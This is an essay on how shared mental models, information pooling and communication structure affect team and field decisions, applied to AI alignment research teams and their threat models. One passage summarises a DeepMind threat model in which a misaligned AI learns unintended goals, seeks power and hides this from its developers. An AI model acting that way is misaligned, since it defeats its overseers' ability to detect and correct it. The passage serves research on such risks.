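Even when a team faces a familiar kind of decision, the evidence can be ambiguous. Each member may have only some of the facts, or everyone may see the same facts but be able to interpret them in several ways. Similar mental models might help members understand each other's evidence, or might lead them all to overlook evidence that does not fit those models.

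### A good candidate whom few people prefer

In a hidden profile, group members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with three people who must choose between A and B. Seven equally convincing facts favour A and four favour B, but each person starts with a different subset of these facts.

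| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Each of the three people knows three facts for A and four for B, so they all prefer B. If they told each other everything, they would see that seven facts favour A and four favour B. But they agree on B before anyone has spoken, so they have little reason to keep talking.

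To see what real groups do, Stasser and Titus had 228 students read about three candidates for student body president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. The researchers divided the facts about B and C so that members would mostly prefer B in some of these groups and split between B and C in others. All the students knew that others in their group might have information they lacked.

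| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Scattered facts, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Scattered facts, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion did not correct the members' incomplete views. In the groups with scattered facts, people remembered more of the winner's good points afterward, but most of these were points they had read before the discussion. Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 52 chose a candidate who had led or tied for the lead before anyone spoke.

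Stasser and Titus had expected the split groups to do better, because disagreement should bring out more facts. The split groups did not do better, probably because their members were arguing about two inferior candidates. Seven groups with scattered facts chose A, and in all seven at least two members had preferred A from the start. So disagreement may help a group find the best option only if someone is already arguing for that option.

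Many later experiments have had similar results. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) summarizes Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies. Groups with scattered facts discussed common facts two standard deviations more than unique ones, and were eight times less likely to make the right decision than fully informed groups. "Eight times less likely" could compare probabilities or odds, though meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes usually compare odds. If fully informed groups are right 83% of the time, as in the first experiment, groups with scattered facts would be right about 10% of the time if the figure compares probabilities, or about 38% if it compares odds.

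### Why common facts come up more often

Nobody has to hide anything for unique facts to go missing. If each member who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n members know it, then

probability that the group discusses it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Stasser and Titus proposed this model in 1987, according to a chapter by Scott Tindale and three colleagues in Hogg and Tindale's *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology* (2001).

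Mentioning a fact may not be enough either. The chapter describes experiments by Gigone and Hastie in which a fact counted for more in a group's judgement the more members had received it beforehand, but saying it aloud gave it no extra weight. The facts affected the group only through the preferences that members brought to the discussion. By contrast, Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that the quality of the decision depended only on how much unique information the members discussed. The two findings conflict on whether a team can fix the problem just by discussing its facts.

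People who know what everyone else knows also seem to be more persuasive. In a 1997 study by Kameda, Ohtsubo and Takezawa, one member of each group of three disagreed with the other two. The group adopted the dissenter's view 67% of the time when the dissenter's information overlapped most with the others', and 42% of the time when it overlapped least. The researchers think overlap makes a person look like an expert. If so, a member with unusual facts will have a harder time convincing the others, even though they have the most to learn from that member.

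Groups discuss more unique facts when they have longer to talk, and fewer when they are under time pressure. Keeping notes during the discussion helped in some experiments, as did telling members that the problem had a correct answer. Stewart and Stasser (1995) made each member the expert on one candidate. This brought out more unique facts only if the whole group knew who the experts were, which supports the case for transactive memory.

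### Common facts and similar models

Hidden-profile experiments vary which facts members have in common, not how members organize those facts. Two doctors with the same test results can have different models and so disagree about what the results mean. Doctors who have read different results can still share a model if they agree about which results would point to an infection. The poor decisions in these experiments are therefore not evidence that similar models distort judgement.

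Stasser and Titus used ratings by other students to decide which points counted as good or bad, so the people in their groups probably had much the same idea of a good president. Most groups whose facts were scattered among members still chose the wrong candidate, so these results aren't evidence that similar models are enough. But the experiment didn't compare groups with similar and different models, so we can't tell whether the shared idea helped at all.

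Other evidence suggests that similar models help people pool what they know. In Resick and colleagues' simulated cities, teams of specialists with more similar models discussed their information in more depth. Familiarity may help too. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when important clues were scattered among members. The strangers tended to add up their individual opinions, while the familiar groups pooled their information. Skilton and Dooley's work would lead one to expect the opposite, although a familiar group need not have similar task models.

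What the members agree on also matters. In experiments, groups discussed more of the information scattered among their members and made better decisions when they shared the understanding that their job was to bring out everyone's facts and combine them before choosing. Schippers and Rus (2021), in *Majority Decision-Making Works Best Under Conditions of Leadership Ambiguity*, argue that voting should work particularly well in teams that share this view of the task and have no clear leader.

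### How a smaller faction can win

When a group has no way to prove which answer is right, the largest faction usually wins. Tindale and his colleagues noticed exceptions in which a smaller faction won because its answer fitted something nearly everyone in the group took for granted. They call what the group takes for granted a shared task representation, and it can be a concept, norm, perspective or way of thinking. It overlaps with a shared task model but can be much narrower, such as a single rule about who has the burden of proof.

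Suppose each member of a group of five has a 40% chance of favouring a particular answer. If the group needs a majority of three to adopt it, it will do so 32% of the time. If the answer fits a common frame so well that two supporters are enough, that rises to 66%. The frame therefore makes the group much more accurate than a typical member working alone when the answer is right, and much less accurate when it is wrong.

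Tindale and his colleagues give examples of shared models that help groups find the right answer and of shared models that bias them. On problems with a provable answer, one or two people who have it can often convince the rest, because everyone accepts the same rules of proof. In mock juries, factions that favour acquittal have an advantage over equally large factions that favour conviction, because all the jurors are told to look for reasonable doubt, which is a bias that courts want.

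Other frames are harder to defend. In one experiment, researchers used biased feedback to teach groups to be cautious about promotions. Minorities who opposed a candidate could then defeat majorities in favour. In another, arguments for continuing with something because of what people had already spent on it were persuasive even when only a minority of members raised them, although such reasoning is usually a mistake.

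A third experiment used a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the loss version, one programme lets 400 people die for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Most people prefer the gamble, though they tend to prefer the certain option when the same outcomes are described as lives saved. Groups that saw the loss version would choose the gamble even when most of their members had preferred the certain option. Both programmes have the same expected number of deaths, so neither choice is clearly wrong, but a team should worry that the wording can lead it to overrule its own majority.

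Dissenters can use a common frame too. In *Asymmetrical Social Influence in Freely Interacting Groups Discussing the Death Penalty*, Smith, Dykema-Engblade and colleagues (2000) studied students at a university where 80% to 85% supported the death penalty and many held strong Christian beliefs. Opponents seem to have gained influence by appealing to those beliefs. Tindale's chapter reports that opponents who did not do this had little or no influence. The paper's abstract says only that the appeal to a common belief system may explain why opponents were persuasive.

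An alignment team might have a similar frame for reading ambiguous test results. If its members assume that a system is safe until someone shows otherwise, two people who find the results reassuring might prevail over three who do not. The opposite assumption would favour the worried side. This is an inference from research on juries and students, and it doesn't show which assumption is better. A team could find out which assumption it is making by asking what result would change its decision.

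### What happens when people talk too early

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing their members. He supports this partly with a computer simulation of people interpreting ambiguous evidence together.

Each simulated person is a network of hypotheses. For example, a sailor who sees a ship's lights at night may wonder whether the ship is approaching or sailing away. Hypotheses that fit together strengthen each other, and those that conflict weaken each other, until the network settles on one coherent interpretation. After that, a piece of contrary evidence has little effect because the other hypotheses all support the current view. The interpretation a network settles on depends on how its hypotheses are connected, what evidence it receives and which way it leans at the start.

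Hutchins then varied how much the networks in a group communicated. Without communication, networks that differed in any of these respects could reach different interpretations, so the group explored more possibilities. Networks that communicated heavily from the beginning settled on one interpretation together and kept it even when the evidence contradicted it.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Three sailors each have a lean between −1 (sure that the ship is sailing away) and 1 (sure that it is approaching). It is in fact approaching, and the evidence weakly supports this. In every round,

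new lean = 1.5 × old lean + evidence + c × average lean of the other two

with anything below −1 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The 1.5 makes each opinion reinforce itself. The evidence is 0.2, and c is 0 when nobody talks and 1 when everyone talks a lot. The sailors start at −0.6, −0.3 and 0.1.

| When they talk | Where they end up |
|---|---|
| Never | −1, 1, 1 |
| From the start | −1, −1, −1 |
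| Only after each has settled | 1, 1, 1 |

With no talking, the third sailor moves from 0.1 to 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.35 in the first round and soon becomes sure of the right answer. With heavy talking, she also adds the others' average of −0.45, which takes her to −0.1, and she never recovers. If the sailors wait to talk until all three have settled, two of them are right and convince the third. The last two rows differ only in timing, with the same people, evidence and amount of influence.

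The unanimous group is also harder to correct. A lone sailor who is sure of the wrong answer starts to change his mind once the evidence exceeds 0.5. When all three sailors are sure of it and keep reassuring each other, the evidence has to exceed 1.5.

Early talking can also help a group, because it amplifies whatever the group leans towards at first. If these sailors had leaned the right way, it would have brought them to the right answer faster. Never talking has a drawback too. In a passage reproduced in *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), Hutchins considers a group in which one member decides for everyone without hearing the others. The members may have explored many interpretations between them, but this wider search is wasted if the interpretations are never brought together.

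The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not how often real teams behave this way. But it suggests that the advice to think separately before meeting only helps a team whose members differ in their mental model, their evidence or their first impression. If all three are the same, the members will reach the same interpretation even without talking to each other.

The simulation is compatible with the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups would have done better to exchange more, because the students needed to exchange facts, while the sailors in the simplified version exchange only conclusions. This suggests that an alignment team with a puzzling test result could share the raw data immediately and have each member write down an interpretation before hearing anyone else's.

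### When disagreement improves decisions

Whether similar models help may also depend on how well a team argues. Kellermanns, Floyd and colleagues (2008), in *The contingent effect of constructive confrontation*, argue that similar models normally improve decisions because members understand each other's perspectives and have less conflict. But in teams with strong norms of constructive confrontation, members expect to challenge each other's ideas openly and know how to do it without damage. These teams can use the wider range of ideas that comes from different models, so less similarity is likely to improve their decisions.

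This is an interaction, which one can write as

decision quality = a + b × similarity + c × norms + d × similarity × norms

where b is positive and d is negative. The effect of similarity is then b + d × norms. As an invented example, let b be 0.3 and d be −0.5, and let norms run from 0 (absent) to 1 (very strong). More similarity improves decisions by 0.3 in a team without such norms, makes no difference at 0.6, and harms decisions by 0.2 in a team with the strongest norms. A study that mixed all these teams and ignored their norms might find almost no effect of similarity, even though it mattered in most of them.

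Some evidence supports the first step of the argument, that similar models reduce conflict. *Understanding the relationship between mental models, conflict and conflict asymmetry* reports a survey of 90 teams of business students on semester-long projects, in which shared models of the team were associated with less conflict of every kind. If that includes useful disagreement about the work, similar models could harm a team. But the survey does not show that these teams made worse decisions, and low conflict may instead have led members to see their team in the same way. In the business competition that Santos and colleagues studied, teams with shared models had less conflict and were also more creative.

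If Kellermanns and colleagues are right, recruiting people with different threat models before an alignment team has learned to argue well could make its decisions worse.

### How strong is the evidence for groupthink?

The best-known warning against too much agreement is groupthink, an idea the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in the early 1970s. In groupthink, members of a cohesive group want unanimity so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. Janis's main examples were American foreign-policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the war in Vietnam.

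Janis proposed that groupthink requires a cohesive group, but that cohesion alone is not enough to cause it. In his account, groupthink becomes more likely if the group is isolated, has a leader who pushes a preferred option, lacks methodical procedures, has members with similar backgrounds and ideology, or is under great stress. Members then feel invulnerable, censor their own doubts and put pressure on dissenters. As a result, they consider few options, ignore risks and make no contingency plans, so the decision will probably turn out badly.

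*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reviewed two decades of research and found little support for the groupthink model as a whole. It identified no study that had tested the full model, and none whose results were entirely consistent with it.

Most of the support for Janis's theory of groupthink came from case studies of decisions that had already failed. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad, and without successful decisions for comparison, nobody can tell whether the supposed causes are unusual. But a 1989 review by McCauley included two successes among eight of Janis's cases. All eight groups were highly cohesive and faced an external threat, so neither factor could separate good decisions from bad ones. McCauley also looked for six other conditions in each case. The six failures had 21 out of a possible 36 (58%), and the two successes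 had 5 out of 12 (42%). Without Watergate, the only case with all six conditions, the figure for the failures falls to 50%.

Experiments also gave little support to the idea that cohesion distorts a group's judgement. Flowers (1977) found that groups suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts when the leader was open to other views, but cohesion made no clear difference. In Leana's 1985 study, members of non-cohesive groups censored themselves more. Moorhead and Montanari (1986) likewise found less self-censorship and more dissent in cohesive teams. An earlier experiment by Courtright had found less disagreement in cohesive groups, but only when they were short of time and had instructions to cooperate.

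This evidence also has limits. The experiments used students working on hypothetical or simulated problems, often in groups with little real cohesion, whereas Janis wrote about presidents and their advisers in a crisis. Aldag and Fuller therefore show that the theory is poorly supported, not that such failures never happen.

Even good evidence for groupthink would have little bearing on shared mental models. Janis attributed groupthink to the wish for unanimity in a close group, and people can want to agree without understanding the problem in the same way. Of the conditions he listed, similar backgrounds and ideology are the closest to shared models, but they are only one of the secondary conditions.

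The condition with the most consistent support was a leader who pushes a preferred option. Aldag and Fuller warn that this finding is partly true by definition, since a group whose leader discourages discussion of alternatives will discuss few of them. Still, on this evidence, an alignment team has more reason to worry about a senior researcher who interprets an ambiguous result before anyone else has spoken than about members who get on well.

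## How well the findings transfer to scientific research

Most teams in the experiments were students who worked on one task for a few hours and then got a score. *A Social-Cognitive Framework of Multidisciplinary Team Innovation* (Paletz and Schunn, 2010) points out that science usually depends on long-lasting groups, which may be the kind social psychologists study least. The table compares typical cases.

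| Feature | Teams in the experiments | Research teams | Findings this weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Minutes or hours, often with little chance to talk | Usually weeks or months, with time to talk | Similar models help through silent coordination |
| Interdependence | Members act together on one task | Members often work alone for days, then combine results | Similar models go with smoother teamwork |
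| Speed of feedback | A score after each round or mission | Months or years, and sometimes no check at all | Teams revise their models and recover after a change |
| Correct reference model | Experts or a computer program supply one | Rarely exists for open questions | Accurate models improve performance |
| Who must succeed | Each team, separately | Often any one team in the field | Whatever helps the average team is best |

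Research teams get slow feedback and can keep a wrong model for years, which weakens the case for similar models and strengthens the worry about narrowing. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes. For 89% of them, only one paper had reported the finding, so a team that got such a claim wrong might never find out.

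The hidden-profile experiments probably transfer better than most. People in a research meeting also have to pool scattered facts before they choose, and more time does not guarantee that they will pool them.

### Generating ideas and choosing between them

Paletz and Schunn distinguish divergent thinking, in which a team produces many different ideas, from convergent thinking, in which it selects and refines the good ones. They call shared mental models "vital" for convergent thinking, because members can't agree on which idea is best unless they see the constraints and trade-offs in a similar way. Mixed expertise helps with divergent thinking, because members with different backgrounds disagree more about the task, search more widely and draw analogies from more fields. But it also makes a shared mental model harder to form.

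This could explain why studies of mixed teams have had inconsistent results. If mixed expertise helps in one phase and hurts in the other, a study that measures only the final outcome may find almost no effect.

Team members can't simply become more alike when it is time to choose, since the team may switch between the two kinds of thinking several times in one meeting. Paletz and Schunn therefore recommend formal roles, so that everyone knows who the expert on each subject is and expects to hear from them. The scientists who ran NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers did something like this. Each discipline sent a representative to the daily planning meeting, where it was normal to ask them for dissenting views before finishing. The framework as a whole is a theory, and the paper does not test it.

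### Field studies of science teams

Some of the support for the framework comes from case studies. DuRussel and Derry (2005) describe a multidisciplinary group studying science and engineering education. The leader expected the group's analyst to use new graphical tools, a computer modeller expected him to create new tools, and the analyst himself expected to use software he already knew. Nobody noticed this gap in the team model in time, so the work broke down and the analyst left.

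Other teams managed with little overlap. Goodwin (2005) described biologists, geochemists and physical oceanographers on a joint mission to sample seawater. They often worked in parallel, but sharing their displays helped them work out how deep their instruments were. In Dunbar's 1990s studies of microbiology laboratories, laboratories whose members had mixed backgrounds solved problems more successfully because they had more analogies to draw on. These studies show how gaps and differences can matter, but they cover too few cases to show how often this happens.

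*Digging into Implicit/Explicit States and Processes* (Paletz and Schunn, 2012) describes a more systematic study of the Mars team, which had over 100 scientists from several disciplines. Cameras recorded hundreds of hours in the main workroom. The researchers transcribed more than 11 hours of conversation, marked every analogy and disagreement, and divided the transcripts into blocks of up to 25 lines. They then tested whether an analogy in one block predicted a disagreement in the next.

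Disagreements about data and about work procedures were about twice as likely after someone compared one thing on Mars with another. Analogies from elsewhere in a discipline or from everyday life had no such effect, nor did analogies taken as a whole. Paletz and Schunn suggest that Mars was the subject team members most assumed they had in common, so they did not notice that they understood it differently.

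This is a guess, because nobody measured the scientists' mental models. The researchers also tested several kinds of analogy and conflict, so one of the links could be due to chance. They did not examine whether the disagreements improved the science. If the guess is right, members of an alignment team might be more likely to have unnoticed differences in how they understand common words, such as "deception", than specialist terms that people stop to explain, though this is an inference from one team of planetary scientists.

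### Dividing the work of a field

A field of many teams may have different needs from the teams within it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. The most reasonable choice for each chemist is to use X-rays, but if they all do and the method fails, nobody finds the structure.

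Kitcher calls the best allocation of people to methods a division of cognitive labour. In one version of his argument, the chance that n people succeed with a method is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance with unlimited people and k is how quickly extra people help. As an invented example, take 20 chemists, with k at 0.2 for both methods and p at 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model building. Like Kitcher, assume that at most one of the methods can work.

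| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49% |
| 14 | 6 | 68% |
| 11 | 9 | 70% |

The last few chemists to use X-rays add almost nothing, so the field does best when 9 of the 20 build models instead. Ambition can bring the chemists close to this split. Suppose each cares only about winning a prize, which is equally likely to go to anyone using the successful method. Some will then move to the less crowded method, until 14 are using X-rays and 6 are building models. With only three chemists, however, all three should use X-rays. A small team may therefore have good reason to concentrate on one approach even when its field should divide its effort.

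Uniform teams can even make a field more varied. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method achieves little until enough people work on it. Suppose again that there are 20 chemists, and each method needs eight people to reach its full potential. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of winning the prize. A single chemist who switches to building models has only a 1.3% chance, so nobody switches alone. But if a laboratory of five switches together, each member has a 4.1% chance, and the field's chance of success rises from 50% to about 70%. Kitcher concludes that directors who can take their whole laboratory with them may help a field spread its efforts.

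A scientist also doesn't have to believe in a theory to work on it. Kitcher argues that it can be reasonable to pursue an idea one considers inferior if enough colleagues are already working on the better one. By analogy, an alignment researcher could work on a threat model because few others are examining it, even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

### When scientists share results quickly

Fast communication can destroy this variety. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They already know how well the old treatment works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Each uses the treatment they think is better. Two of them, C and D, favor the new treatment and try it. It is in fact better, but both get discouraging results.

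A discouraging result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. A researcher who learns of one should multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds (0.4 / 0.6). D starts with a probability of 0.66, which is odds of 1.94 to 1. One discouraging result lowers the odds to 1.29 to 1, and a second lowers them to 0.86 to 1, or a probability of 0.46.

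| Probability that the new treatment is better | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiments | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| If C and D see only their own results | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| If everyone sees both results | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

If everyone sees both results, all four choose the old treatment. Nobody then produces the evidence that could change their minds, so they lose the better treatment for good. If D had not heard about C's result, she would have tried again.

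The chance of two discouraging results in the first round is 16%, but the researchers can also be unlucky later. If they continue in the same way, the chance that everyone eventually abandons the better treatment is 44% when they share every result and 30% when C and D see only their own. (These two figures extend Zollman's example and are not in his paper.) Isolation also has a drawback, because A and B never hear about good results from the new treatment.

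Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, each scientist saw only the results of two neighbours in a ring, and in others, everyone saw all the results. The rings were more likely to settle on the better option but took longer. He also tested every possible network of three to six people and found much the same trade-off between reliability and speed. With fewer connections, a run of unlucky results misleads only part of the group, and someone is more likely to keep testing the better option.

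### How far this result holds

Zollman's simulations compared an option that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated them with a much wider range of values. For groups of ten who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below 2% when the better option worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from the ring even when the options were almost equal. With 100 scientists, the ring always found the better option, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

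Similarly, if the four medical researchers' results each pointed the right way 90% of the time instead of 60%, their chance of abandoning the better treatment would be about 1.2% whether or not they shared their results.

Sharing less helps noticeably only when learning is hard because there are few scientists, little data in each round and only a small difference between the options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better for some scientists to keep testing the less popular option, or for the field to demand more data before it drops a hypothesis. Both preserve variety without hiding evidence from anyone. In a draft of the paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published version is more cautious.

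Some alignment questions, such as how future systems might behave, may fall in the range where fast sharing is risky, because few people study them and there is little direct evidence. Questions that researchers can test thousands of times on an existing system are less likely to fall in that range. This is only a rough guide, since Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models.

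The best-known historical example is also doubtful. Zollman and others have used the history of stomach ulcers to show how one widely known result can mislead a field. In 1954 a prominent doctor named Palmer reported that he found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Researchers supposedly then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which turned out in the 1980s to be largely right. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed papers from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the idea. Earlier studies had blamed the wrong bacteria and others could not replicate them, while treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples of harm from fast communication may be hard to find.

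### Why slow learners can help

The need for some temporary variety has broader support than the advice to share less. James March described one form of it in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). In his simulation, the members of an organization hold beliefs about a set of facts, and the organization has an official view of the same facts. In every round, members adopt parts of the official view, and the official view moves towards the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is.

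When everyone learns the official view quickly, they soon agree, and the organization has nothing more to learn from them. Slow learners keep their unusual beliefs longer, which gives the organization time to adopt the correct ones. March found that a mixture of fast and slow learners could therefore leave an organization with more accurate knowledge. When members learned quickly, replacing some of them also helped. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge was less likely to duplicate the organization's.

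*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that stubborn members, noisy communication and sparse networks all help groups by keeping several solutions under consideration while the group works towards agreement. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. The variety has to be temporary, though, because a field that never agrees can't use what it has learned.

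### Do findings from close-knit groups replicate less often?

Danchev and colleagues looked for similar effects in real research. A typical claim in their data is that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active. They compared these claims with a large set of automated experiments that had tested the same drugs and genes independently of the published results. A claim counted as replicated if the automated experiments found an effect in the same direction. The claims and experiments agreed 55.6% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from random matching.

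To study the role of collaboration, the researchers selected 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and showed a consistent effect in the automated experiments. They measured how centralized each claim was, meaning how far a few authors dominated the papers about it. The odds of replication for the most centralized claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralized (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). For example, if one of the least centralized claims had a 75% chance of replicating, one of the most centralized would have a 52% chance. Claims also replicated less often when the papers behind them shared more authors, methods or references.

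Papers with an author in common agreed about a claim 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Yet claims from closely connected groups were less likely to replicate. Similarly, members of a team can have similar mental models that are inaccurate.

The study does not prove that independence caused the better results. Independent laboratories may prefer to follow up effects that are strong and easy to reproduce, which would make their claims look more reliable. Like the studies of repeated collaboration, the study also measured who worked together but did not measure how similarly they thought. It is therefore better evidence for having separate teams check a result than for mixing mental models within one team.

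### A uniform team in a varied field

A field can contain many different views even if the members of each team agree with each other. Each team can then coordinate easily while the field explores several possibilities. This suggests that an alignment team could reasonably settle on one threat model if other teams are working on different ones.

This only works if the other teams differ. Ten teams whose members trained together, read the same papers and follow the same senior researchers may all think alike. Surveys of alignment researchers can give some idea of how varied their views are. Variety is also of little use if nobody can tell which team is right. In Kitcher's example, chemists will recognize the correct structure when someone finds it, and in March's model, the organization can tell which members to learn from, but alignment teams often have no such check. Teams with different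 threat models still need enough common ground to judge each other's evidence.

It also matters whether one success is enough. If one team invents a useful safety method, the others can adopt it. But when ten companies each have to decide whether a powerful system is safe to release, a single mistake could cause serious harm. If each company is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

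A uniform team may therefore be acceptable when it is looking for new methods, but risky when it is the last to check a system before release. Another team that would spot a problem the first team missed can help only if it has access to the system and the power to delay the release. Otherwise, the team making the release decision needs members with different threat models.

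## What alignment researchers agree and disagree about

Alignment researchers have argued about how alike their views should be, and several surveys have tried to find out how alike they are.

### The case for a common threat model

Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued for threat models in a February 2021 talk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can.) The talk's announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, explains that deciding what to research in alignment is notoriously hard. With a good threat model, researchers can ask how much a piece of research would reduce the chance of the catastrophe that the model describes.

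His slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide a threat model into a development model of how people come to build a powerful AI system and a risk model of how that system leads to catastrophe. He compared three examples.

| Threat model | Development model | Risk model | What it lets researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that maximizes some measure of success | None | It seeks power, resources and its own survival | Propose solutions, but not judge how likely the danger is |
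| Reinforcement learning or language models | These methods lead to AGI | None | Judge how likely such systems are, but not propose solutions |
| Bad generalization (Shah's own) | Neural networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills | The world changes, and the system adapts competently but stops doing what people want | Both |

Shah's own threat model suggested several projects, such as searching for cases of bad generalization during training or having a system fall back on safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But he concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model.

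In 2022, some of DeepMind's safety researchers tried to agree on a threat model. *Clarifying AI X-risk* says they wanted to get better at generating and ranking research projects. They asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, if it caused one.

In the threat model they settled on, companies scale up existing deep-learning methods and train the system with human feedback. Some of the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, and the system learns goals that go wrong in new situations. It ends up planning towards a goal nobody intended, seeks power and hides this from its developers. Important people do not understand the warning signs, and it is hard to tell what is happening inside the system.

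The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* gives examples of judging a threat model by its usefulness for research. It criticizes a well-known argument by Joe Carlsmith for not explaining how the dangerous systems come about, which makes it hard to derive concrete research questions. It praises one by Richard Ngo for describing a specific deep-learning system, because that makes the threat easier to study in experiments. Sorting the threat models also revealed a possible gap, since none of those reviewed described a catastrophe that involves many interacting AI systems and is caused by goals that generalize badly.

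These are good reasons for a researcher to have a threat model, but weaker reasons for everyone on a team to have the same one. A common threat model lets a team rank its projects on one scale. If one member fears deception and another fears accidents among interacting systems, a project on detecting lies might be at the top of the first member's list and the bottom of the second's. But the team could rank its projects under both threat models and do some of the top projects from each list.

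The DeepMind consensus was also narrower than it may sound, because the question assumed that a catastrophe had happened. Two people could give the same answer even if one put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%. *Clarifying AI X-risk* itself notes that researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is and what would count as a solution.

### The case for variety

Critics of a uniform field worry about correlated mistakes. If most researchers learned about AI risk from the same few books and essays, they may share a false assumption that nobody is in a position to notice. For example, some early arguments did not separate a sudden jump to AGI from a later jump from AGI to superintelligence. Critics say such arguments persisted because too few people questioned their shared assumptions.

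Others reply that many researchers know the early arguments but accept only parts of them, and that some formed their own views before they joined the field. Researchers who have read the same arguments don't necessarily have similar mental models.

*How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that newcomers who learn from established researchers also absorb their assumptions about what kind of problem alignment is, which makes it hard for them to explore a very different approach. Conjecture thought no existing approach was likely to solve the whole problem, so it wanted far more people to work on the problem from different angles.

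Transformer's December 2025 news article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that research gathers in a few clusters because funders and researchers live and work close together in a few cities. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. He may be right, but researchers could also have chosen it because it looked promising. According to the article, a close community also has an advantage, since people can exchange results quickly and don't have to vet strangers.

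### An incubator for unusual ideas

Conjecture tried to create more variety with Refine, a programme that ran from August to October 2022 and aimed to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. Five participants spent two weeks on the history of science and on how people can gain knowledge about alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas and getting feedback. The programme used a generalist mentor to avoid passing on one researcher's assumptions.

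Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

The organizer, Adam, attributed this partly to recruitment. None of the participants was British or American, but Refine had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which many alignment researchers already came from. Applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and Refine was unlikely to find, say, a linguist or a sociologist.

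He also thought the programme should have begun by teaching participants about alignment and the state of the art in detail. So even someone who wanted radically new agendas came to think that participants needed more common ground first. This fits the earlier point that a team can only use an unusual idea if its members understand it.

Refine's participants also published about 25 posts, and every participant said they would highly recommend the programme. Another researcher thought the target was too harsh, because even a well-run programme would rarely produce a new direction and its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach.

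Refine involved five people for three months and had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence about whether variety helps research. It provides stronger evidence that a programme recruiting through the usual channels is unlikely to find very different thinkers. Conjecture planned no second cohort, partly because the organizer had come to doubt that creating new agendas was the right goal.

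### How eight colleagues rated the same arguments

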